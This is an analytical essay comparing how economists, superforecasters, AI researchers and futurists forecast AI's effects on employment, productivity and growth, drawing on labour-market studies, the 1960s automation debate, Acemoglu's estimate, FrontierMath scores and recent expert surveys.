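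The economists suggest that language models are good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. If they're right, Polanyi's distinction still matters, but it now separates junior from senior workers in the same occupation rather than one occupation from another.

Critics doubted that AI was the main cause of the decline. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and advertised software jobs started falling that year, before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing jobs within a company controls for a general slump there, but not for a decision to hire fewer programmers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they left out technology companies and computing occupations. This makes the interest-rate explanation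 less convincing, but doesn't fully settle when the decline began.

Other researchers studied workers of all ages and found little change. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT than it had when the internet was new. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of chatbot use with official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. These results don't contradict the payroll study, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and a fall in their employment can easily go unnoticed in a national average.

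In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, tried to improve on the exposure scores by adding data on how people were using the company's Claude models. They found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, but 22- to 25-year-olds were starting jobs in those occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Unemployment figures may not capture this effect, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, and a graduate who hasn't found a first job isn't counted under any occupation.

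So far, the exposure scores have been poor at predicting which occupations would shrink and better at predicting where young people would find it harder to get started. Even if AI caused the whole 13% gap, that is much smaller than the loss of half of entry-level office jobs that Dario Amodei warned about. The scores were mostly reasonable estimates of which tasks language models could speed up, but they didn't account for how employers would respond. Many employers seem so far to have kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners.

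## Who was right about total employment, productivity and growth?

Forecasters who misjudge individual occupations can still be right about total employment, because people who can't find work in one occupation often find it in another. Long before modern AI, people argued about whether a whole economy would run short of jobs, and enough time has passed since the American debate of the 1960s to see who was right.

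### The automation debate of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. Their main concern was "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. They argued that it would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less human labour, so wages could no longer be the main way of distributing income. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

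They had some reason to worry, because American unemployment had averaged more than 5% in every year since 1958. Later in 1964 Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the head of IBM and the leader of the car workers' union. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission agreed that machines were destroying particular jobs, but argued that total employment depended on whether demand for goods and services kept up with what workers could produce.

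The argument rests on simple arithmetic:

growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour − growth in hours per worker

If output per hour grows by 3% a year, the labour force grows by 1.5% and working hours stay the same, output has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment from rising. The commission found that productivity had grown faster since the Second World War than before it, but not so fast that demand couldn't catch up. It blamed the high unemployment on slow growth in demand, which the government could raise by cutting taxes or spending more. It also recommended an income floor and public jobs for people whom growth left behind, so it was closer to the memorandum on policy than in its forecast.

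| Year | Americans in civilian work | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 69.3 million | 5.2% |
| 1969 | 77.9 million | 3.5% |
| 1985 | 107.2 million | 7.2% |
| 2000 | 136.9 million | 4.0% |

The commission was right, and its opponents had predicted something different. The economist Charles Killingsworth told Congress in 1963 that automation had changed the skills employers wanted. He expected employers to run short of educated workers before extra demand helped most of the unemployed. Congress cut taxes in 1964, demand grew quickly, and unemployment fell to 3.5% by 1969. The Vietnam War complicates the result, because the draft took young men out of the civilian labour force. Even so, employers hired many of the less educated workers Killingsworth had expected them to pass over.

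The memorandum was wrong about technology as well as jobs. For about two decades from 1973, American productivity grew at roughly half its earlier rate. The almost unlimited productive capacity that the memorandum predicted didn't arrive, so there was no test of whether demand could keep up with it.

### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In the same book, he predicted that full employment would last.

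Simon relied on comparative advantage, the idea that people should specialise in whatever they are least bad at compared with others. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 100 pages of accounts or do 10 repairs, and a person can produce 10 pages or do 5 repairs. The machine is better at both, but using it for one repair means losing 10 pages of accounts, while using the person means losing only 2. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to use machines for accounts and people for repairs.

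The argument implies that people will have work, but not that it will pay well. In the example, an hour of a person's repairs is worth half an hour of machine time. If companies can buy as much machine time as they want at $20 an hour, they won't pay the person more than $10 an hour. If the price falls to $2, they won't pay more than $1. Simon expected real wages to rise, which requires people to remain necessary for at least some of the work.

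Simon was badly wrong about AI, his own field, but broadly right about jobs. By 1985 computers were still far from able to do every kind of work a person could do, and 36 million more Americans had jobs than in 1965. Unemployment was 7.2%, too high to count as full employment but far below the mass unemployment that others had feared.

This supports Simon's economics less than it seems to. He had predicted that people would keep their jobs even though machines could do everything. His reasoning about jobs may have been sound, but employment in 1985 couldn't show whether it was, because machines still couldn't do everything.

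### Workers and horses

Some economists were less reassuring. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued in 1983 that human labour would become less important in production, as horses had on farms. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses were as strong as before, but tractors had become so cheap that a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it.

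Leontief's comparison is a direct reply to the argument from comparative advantage. That argument applied to horses too, since there was always some farm work at which they had the smallest disadvantage relative to machines. Leontief knew the comparison had limits, and remarked that horses might have fared differently if they had been able to vote. Unlike horses, people can also own the machines, learn new trades and prefer to buy some services from other people.

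He gave no date for the decline of human labour, but he did make a checkable forecast. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and Faye Duchin modelled the American economy industry by industry. They estimated that with intensive automation, the country could produce the same goods in 2000 with over 20 million fewer workers than it would need with older technology. They expected clerical work to shrink most as a share of employment. They were estimating labour saved rather than jobs lost, and total employment rose by about 36 million between 1983 and 2000.

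Economists disagreed about automation in the 1980s, as they do about AI now. The majority was right about the next few decades, but Leontief's comparison of workers to horses can't be dismissed, because the number of working horses in America also grew for most of a century after steam engines appeared.

### Acemoglu's small number

The most influential low estimate of AI's economic effects comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each. If tasks that account for 10% of the economy's costs become 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 2%.

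Acemoglu needed four numbers:

- About 19.9% of the economy's tasks were exposed to AI, based on the scores in *GPTs are GPTs*.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27%.
- Labour made up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of tasks affected, about 4.6% (0.199 × 0.23). Multiplying the last two gives the total cost saving, about 14.4% (0.27 × 0.535). The product of these two results is 0.66%.

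Acemoglu's figure is the gain over the whole decade in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It comes to less than 0.07% a year. He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments he used had tested fairly easy tasks, and he put the ten-year gain nearer 0.5% after allowing for harder ones.

Other economists predicted much larger gains. In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs predicted in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. They also expected it to raise world GDP by 7%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), used Acemoglu's formula with a wider range of published inputs. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24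 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. When they instead assumed that AI would resemble the earlier electricity and computing revolutions, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

A fourth estimate, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), combined Acemoglu's framework with a timeline based on the adoption of technologies such as the computer. The table converts all the forecasts into a total gain over about ten years.

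| Estimate | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 7% (range 0.7% to 13%) |
| Aghion and Bunel, earlier technologies | 8% to 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | 16% |

The top and bottom rows slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because Goldman Sachs forecast output per hour of work, which also rises when companies buy more equipment. On that measure Acemoglu's estimate would be a little over 1%, but Goldman's is still more than ten times as large. Both forecasts came from economists, so it makes little sense to judge economists as a group on AI and productivity.

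### Which inputs have held up?

Acemoglu published his inputs, so it's possible to check them years before his forecast resolves.

His figure for exposure now looks too low. It came from ratings of what language models could do around the time GPT-4 appeared, and the models can now do programming jobs that take hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a test of economically valuable tasks on which AI matched or outperformed up to 47% of industry professionals. That result is hard to reconcile with only a fifth of tasks being exposed, although the test doesn't measure exposure.

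The 23% figure for profitable use has held up worst. Acemoglu took it from *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. The paper describes a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could do the checking, but it would save only about $14,000 a year in wages, less than it would cost to build and run. Language models don't require a custom system like this, and an office worker can start using one for a few dollars a month or for free.

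People have adopted language models quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults used them at work by the middle of 2025. By the end of that year, 5.7% of work was done with AI's help. Acemoglu had expected AI to affect 4.6% of tasks over a decade, so use seems to have passed his forecast in about two years. The two measures aren't the same, though, since "help" may mean one quick question.

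Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% labour saving has held up better, although it came from only two experiments. In one, professionals wrote documents such as press releases about 40% faster with ChatGPT. In the other, customer support agents resolved 14% more problems an hour. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who measured the 5.7%, also asked workers how much time AI saved them. The answers came to about 1.6% of all working hours. If workers spent 5.7% of their hours using AI and would have needed another 1.6% without it, AI cut the time for that work by about 22%.

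Those were workers' own estimates, which may be wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In a Danish survey, chatbot users reported saving only about 3% of their total working time. Workers may also spend the time they save on checking the AI's work or on longer breaks.

Even with Acemoglu's savings figure, using AI for 5.7% of work would already give a gain of 0.82%, more than he estimated for the entire decade. His estimate is probably too low, mainly because he expected businesses to find few profitable uses for AI. Slow adoption is one of the most common reasons economists give for expecting small effects.

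### Productivity statistics

A gain of 0.82% spread over several years would be almost impossible to find in the official figures. American productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is how much it would rise in a year if the quarter's growth continued, and the actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9%. Productivity rose 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6%. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter.

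Growth of 2.1% is close to the American average since 1947, somewhat faster than in the 2010s and well below the rate during the boom that began in the mid-1990s. It would be consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with AI having no effect.

One year of productivity data can settle little. Suppose annual productivity growth normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, and AI adds *d* points a year. The extra growth would then take roughly (2 × 1.3 / *d*)² years to stand out by two standard errors. That is three years if Goldman Sachs is right that *d* is 1.5, about 15 years with Aghion and Bunel's median of 0.68, and centuries with Acemoglu's estimate. Productivity statistics could therefore show fairly soon that Goldman was right, but they can only fail to refute Acemoglu's figure, never confirm it.

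A year of ordinary growth doesn't refute Goldman Sachs's forecast either, because the ten years it covered were supposed to begin once businesses had widely adopted AI. Later in 2023, the bank's economists said they expected a measurable effect on American GDP from 2027.

Total output is an even less reliable guide, because GDP includes the money companies spend on building AI. A new data centre raises GDP even if the AI inside never makes anyone more productive. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4% of GDP. Much of the equipment was imported, so the net effect was smaller. In the euro area, digital investment made up about 3.3% of the economy in the first six months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects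 on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

A quiet period has misled economists before. Solow, who sat on the 1966 commission, joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Eight years later American productivity growth roughly doubled, and it stayed high for about a decade. Anyone who had concluded by 1990 that computers would have no large effect would have been wrong, even though the data were good.

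### Missing white-collar jobs

The employment figures show more signs of change. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report extends the 2005 to 2019 trend in American white-collar employment, which would have led to about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

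More than half the gap therefore comes from growth that didn't happen. The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people rather than laying more off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, that share hardly changed.

The size of the gap depends on the trend used for comparison. April 2023 came soon after a wave of pandemic hiring, which makes the later fall look worse, and interest rates had also risen sharply. The researchers acknowledge that both may have contributed. RAISE US also has an interest in finding a problem, since it began with more than $500 million to help workers change careers. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

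The gap of 1.5 million jobs is a little under 1% of the American labour force. Even if AI caused all of it, that is far from mass unemployment, though it is about 4.5% of the white-collar jobs the trend implied. The median expert in LEAP's early rounds forecast a shortfall of the same percentage by 2030, with white-collar employment growing by 2% instead of 6.8%. The match is partly a coincidence, because LEAP asked about growth from 2025 onwards and the Burning Glass gap includes everything since 2019. But the experts were at least right to expect white-collar employment to fall behind its trend.

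A different kind of data also suggests that hiring is the problem. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young people. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing jobs any faster.

Slower hiring raises unemployment even if layoffs don't increase. If a share *s* of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find work, unemployment settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*). With *s* at 1.5% and *f* at 35%, the rate is 4.1%. If *f* drops to 28% and *s* stays the same, the rate rises to 5.1%.

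The Yale Budget Lab's first study, in October 2025, found only a modest change in the mix of occupations. It also found that the mix began changing faster before AI was widespread at work, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The lab repeated its analysis on 14 October 2026 and, EconoTimes reports, again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

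The lab measures change in the job mix with an index of dissimilarity. The index is half the sum of |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| across all occupations, where *a*ᵢ is occupation *i*'s share of all workers at the start and *b*ᵢ is its share later. It gives the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of workers to 45%, 30% and 25%, the index is 5%. But if every occupation shrinks by a tenth, the shares don't change and the index stays at zero. It also can't detect a company replacing its junior accountants with fewer, more experienced ones.

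The evidence is also mixed for new graduates, whom a hiring slowdown should hurt most. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in their unemployment in June, July and August 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result didn't change when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates from the most exposed subjects, initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%.

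Both results can be true. Only some graduates studied exposed subjects, so a fall among that group looks smaller in an average over all graduates. The Census paper also attributes part of the drop in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, and those graduates, such as someone with an accounting degree who works in a shop, are not unemployed.

### Did economists earn the credit?

Economists who predicted no large effect on total employment or growth have been right so far, as has almost everyone else. Todd, whose other AI forecasts were higher than most, wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Even people who expect AI to transform the economy in the 2030s mostly expected 2026 to look ordinary.

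The correct forecast that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment is therefore little evidence of which group forecasts better. Suppose one economist believes AI will never have a large effect, and one AI researcher believes it will have an enormous effect from 2031. Both might have given a 95% chance of normal employment in 2026. They would get the same score, which would be no reason to trust either one more about 2035. The claim that AI will have no large effect in the long run is still untested.

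In the 1960s the commission's economists explained why unemployment was high and predicted that extra demand would reduce it, while Killingsworth predicted that it mostly wouldn't. Demand rose and unemployment fell, as the economists had expected. No comparable disagreement about AI and total employment has yet been settled.

Economists deserve some credit for weighting each task by its share of the economy's costs, as Acemoglu's formula does. Forecasters who went straight from benchmark scores to economic growth missed this step. The weighting helps explain how AI could make major progress in mathematics without visibly affecting GDP. The US government counts fewer than 3,000 people employed as mathematicians, so even if AI did all their work for free, the direct saving would be too small to notice.

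The same formula may fail if AI keeps improving. Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes, and Acemoglu applied it only to cost savings on existing tasks. He left out faster scientific research, which could eventually raise productivity in every industry, because he didn't expect AI to speed up research much within ten years. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 makes that assumption riskier than it was in 2024.

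Many economists have become less certain. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, notes that those who had doubted AI's effects on employment were starting to take the possibility of future disruption seriously. Others still expect the pattern of the 1960s to continue. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause unemployment as high as in 2009 to 2013 that lasts even longer, although he expects painful changes for many workers. He asks those who predict both very fast growth and mass unemployment what the extra output would be used for, a question similar to the commission's about demand.

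Berger expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in unemployment, while Dario Amodei has warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% by 2030. If the rate stays near its present level until then, Berger will have the better record. If it reaches 12% during a recession, economists will have to work out how much of the rise was due to AI before they can judge the two forecasts.

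## Does a profession's way of thinking produce predictable errors?

Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, and economists have so far been right that AI would change total employment and growth little. How each group thinks may help explain these results. A habit of thought counts as a bias only if it produces errors in one direction, on questions where the habit matters, and more often in that group than in others who answer the same questions. The biases people usually suspect in all four groups are specific enough to test this way.

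### Four suspected habits

Superforecasters start from how often similar events have happened before (the base rate) and move away from it only for a strong reason. That should make them too cautious when a field speeds up and more accurate than enthusiasts when it doesn't. The 2022 tournament (XPT) fits both predictions, since they did worse than the experts on AI and better on hydrogen and carbon capture. A general lack of skill would have hurt them on all three, so the results are fairly good evidence of a bias towards the status quo.

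The Millennium Prize problems show how reasoning from base rates works. The Clay Institute announced the seven problems in 2000, and by the middle of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. At a steady rate of one every 25 years, the chance of another solution would be about 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030. LEAP's experts gave the same median forecasts for AI solving one of the problems or substantially helping to solve one. The experts may have reached these numbers another way, but the calculation uses no information about AI. Superforecasters gave similar answers to everyone else, so they weren't unusually cautious on this question.

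Economists look for bottlenecks, expect businesses to adopt new technology slowly, and remember that earlier warnings of mass unemployment were wrong. If these habits bias them, we would expect them to underestimate the effects even of AI that they agree is very capable. Their record on shorter-term questions is mixed. Acemoglu expected businesses to find few profitable uses for AI, which now looks wrong, but the economists who forecast the result of METR's trial greatly overestimated how much time AI would save programmers.

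One suspicion about AI researchers is that they see a machine do a task and conclude too quickly that it can do the whole job, as Geoffrey Hinton did with radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers prominent public predictions, of which five had been settled by September. The only successful one was about capability, predicting that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were about work, predicting that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" forecasts, and two of the three about work came from company heads. Ordinary AI researchers seem to make the opposite mistake. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, they expected it to take 69 years for machines to go from being able to do every task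 to being able to do every occupation.

The second suspicion, that researchers overrate the difficulty of problems they know well, is plausible, but comparisons with non-experts don't support it. Bryan Caplan overrated the difficulty of his own economics exam, and biologists did the same with the virology test. If knowing a problem well caused the error, people without that knowledge should have done better, but superforecasters also misjudged the virology test, and the public's forecasts on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath were further off than the experts'.

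Critics accuse futurists of extending exponential curves too far and forgetting that governments, companies and customers have to act before a technology changes anything. Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 fit both complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay fits only the second, because he was most accurate when he extended curves and least accurate when he predicted politics and culture. Institutions also sometimes move faster than futurists expect. The United States restricted chip exports to China more than a year earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The evidence that futurists misjudge institutions is limited to a handful of writers.

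### A trend on the wrong scale

Todd admits to an error that anyone could make. In early 2025 he hadn't fully appreciated that if AI progresses steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. The log-odds scale, which converts a score *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), gives a similar result and keeps forecasts from exceeding 100%.

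The choice of scale matters most when scores are very low or very high. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. After another four years, it will be 12% if it keeps gaining two percentage points a year, but 42% if its log-odds keep rising by the same amount each year.

Extrapolating in log-odds, the better scale, would still have badly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The best AI score was about 24% at the end of 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025, or −1.15 and −0.38 in log-odds, a rise of 0.78 in a year. Nine more months at that rate would add 0.58 and bring the score to 55% by September 2026. The actual score was 94%, or 2.75 in log-odds, which suggests that AI improved more than five times as fast as the trend. A straight line in ordinary percentages gives 53%, so the choice of scale made almost no difference here.

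But much of that surprise arose because the scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June and dealt with errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. If a third of the official answers were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67% on the old version.

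The starting score is doubtful too. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI had announced two scores for its o3 model, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and that it was unclear how the company had got the higher one.

The table repeats the calculation with rough corrections. These assume that AI got no credit on the faulty problems and would do as well on corrected versions of them as it did on the other problems.

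| Assumption | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Trend's forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as published | 24% | 40.7% | 55% |
| A third of problems were faulty | 36% | 61% | 77% |
| 42% of problems were faulty | 41% | 70% | 85% |
| A third were faulty, and o3 really scored 10% | 15% | 61% | 89% |

Under the second and third assumptions, AI improved two to three times as fast as the trend, which is still a large acceleration. Under the last, the trend forecast was nearly right.

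Leaked answers are another possible explanation, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has most of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the problems OpenAI could see in full with those Epoch had held back. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see in full and 42% of those held back. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's access, yet its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's own new model scored 97.6%.

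A forecaster who extends a trend should therefore use several scores from the same version of a test and allow for faulty questions that may keep scores down. Even a good trend line doesn't show when the pace will change. Todd says a big reason his early forecasts were too low was that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the new one.

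### If AI becomes very capable

Karger and colleagues examined the suspicion about economists by asking people to assume rapid AI progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents forecast US economic growth, employment and inequality, first based on what they expected to happen and then under each of three scenarios.

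The rapid scenario is much the same as LEAP's. In it, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people and at least as cheaply and reliably, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario describes only what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use it.

The table gives each group's average probability of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 and its median forecasts for mid-century. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049, and labour force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

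| Group | Moderate or rapid progress | Growth, expected | Growth, if rapid | Participation in 2050, expected | Participation in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups' forecasts for the years to 2030 were even closer. All four expected growth of 2.4% or 2.5% a year. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists expected 3.3%, the public 3.5%, and the other two groups 3.7%.

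An extra percentage point of annual growth compounds, so by 2050 the American economy would be 25% larger at the rates economists forecast for the rapid scenario than at the rates they actually expected. They also thought the richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for roughly half of the fall in labor force participation, or about 10 million jobs. The country has seen similar growth and inequality before, though, and no group's median forecast came near the 30% or so annual growth that some researchers have discussed for AI this capable.

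The economists' written reasons match their reputation. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote more about scientific breakthroughs. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still mean much in such a world, and asked whether it would include economic activity in space.

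But superforecasters were sometimes more cautious than economists. Assuming rapid progress, economists expected people to use generative AI for 62% of working hours in 2050, while superforecasters expected 33%. Superforecasters also gave rapid progress the lowest probability, 12.6% on average, compared with 14% from economists and 18% from the public. Yet if rapid progress did happen, superforecasters expected it to raise growth more than economists did. They seem cautious mostly about whether and how quickly things will change.

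Economists' training showed most clearly in their forecasts for particular kinds of work. They expected jobs in care, health and personal services to grow by 2030, and jobs for clerks, machine operators and assemblers to shrink. These forecasts resemble the older theory that machines take over routine work. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between them and the scores in *GPTs are GPTs* for how exposed occupations are to language models. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected white-collar workers to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, about the same as now, and the blue-collar share to fall from 13% to 8%. Superforecasters expected the white-collar share to drop to 16% in that scenario.

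The economists may be expecting the wrong jobs to disappear, because AI has so far been much better at mathematics and programming than robots have been at folding laundry. But the rapid scenario includes very capable robots, and employment in 2050 depends on much more than what machines can do.

### Pace or effects?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

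Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about AI's pace or about its effects. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2% without rapid AI progress and 4% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3%, and they disagree only about AI's pace. If both instead give it a 30% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 7%, they disagree only about its effects.

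The researchers measured both kinds of disagreement in the real forecasts. For several questions, each respondent had given a middle estimate, a low figure that the result had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Respondents gave one set of answers for what they expected overall and another for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each set and worked out what each person's answers implied about a world without rapid progress. They then combined everyone's curves and split the total variance into four parts. These are the economists' results for two of the questions.

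| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about whether progress will be rapid | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In forecasts of growth, the economists' disagreement about AI's effects was therefore more than 50 times as large as their disagreement about the pace of AI progress. In forecasts of participation, it was about 200 times as large. Both kinds of disagreement were smaller than the economists' own uncertainty. The AI industry and policy group disagreed about effects slightly less than the economists did in forecasts of growth in 2030, but more in forecasts of participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects made up 62%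 of the group's variance.

These results are easy to overinterpret, because the part due to pace also depends on how much people think AI will matter. It equals

(difference in average growth between scenarios)² × (variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress)

The published shares imply that the economists expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth, and that their probabilities of rapid progress typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points. Disagreement about pace therefore contributed (1 × 0.08)², or 0.0064, which is 0.3% of the total variance of 2.23. If they had expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about pace would have contributed 0.64, more than the 0.36 that came from disagreement about effects.

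Economists' disagreement about pace looks unimportant partly because most of them think even very capable AI would have a modest effect on growth. The same amount of disagreement could look important in a group that expected such AI to cause explosive growth. Cunningham may therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth, even if he is wrong about these economists.

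The researchers also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists disagreed strongly about which was more likely. A quarter of them gave slow progress a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were close, at 2.0% and 2.6%, so separating the scenarios would add only about 1% or 2% to the share due to pace.

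Two people may also imagine different things when they read about "rapid" progress, and this problem is harder to measure. If one pictures AI that barely meets the description and the other pictures something far beyond it, their disagreement about pace will look like disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much. When respondents departed from the scenarios in their written answers, most did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

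### Rival explanations

The strongest evidence that economists think differently comes from LEAP, whose panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. If AI progressed rapidly, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5% a year by 2030, while the median economist expected 3%. Greater optimism about AI progress doesn't explain the gap, because the computer scientists' median probability of rapid progress was 15%, lower than the economists' 20%. LEAP had earlier found only small differences between professions, but it had asked mostly about AI's abilities and adoption.

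Even so, many individuals don't fit the pattern. A quarter of the LEAP economists expected growth of at least 4.8% in the rapid scenario, and a quarter of the computer scientists expected 3.5% or less. In the original survey, which asked about growth in the late 2040s with rapid AI, the most cautious quarter expected 3.0% or less among economists and 3.1% or less in the AI industry and policy group. The two groups differed mainly in their highest forecasts, with a quarter of the AI group expecting 10% or more and a quarter of economists expecting 4.5% or more. Much of the difference therefore comes from a large minority of people who expect AI to transform the economy.

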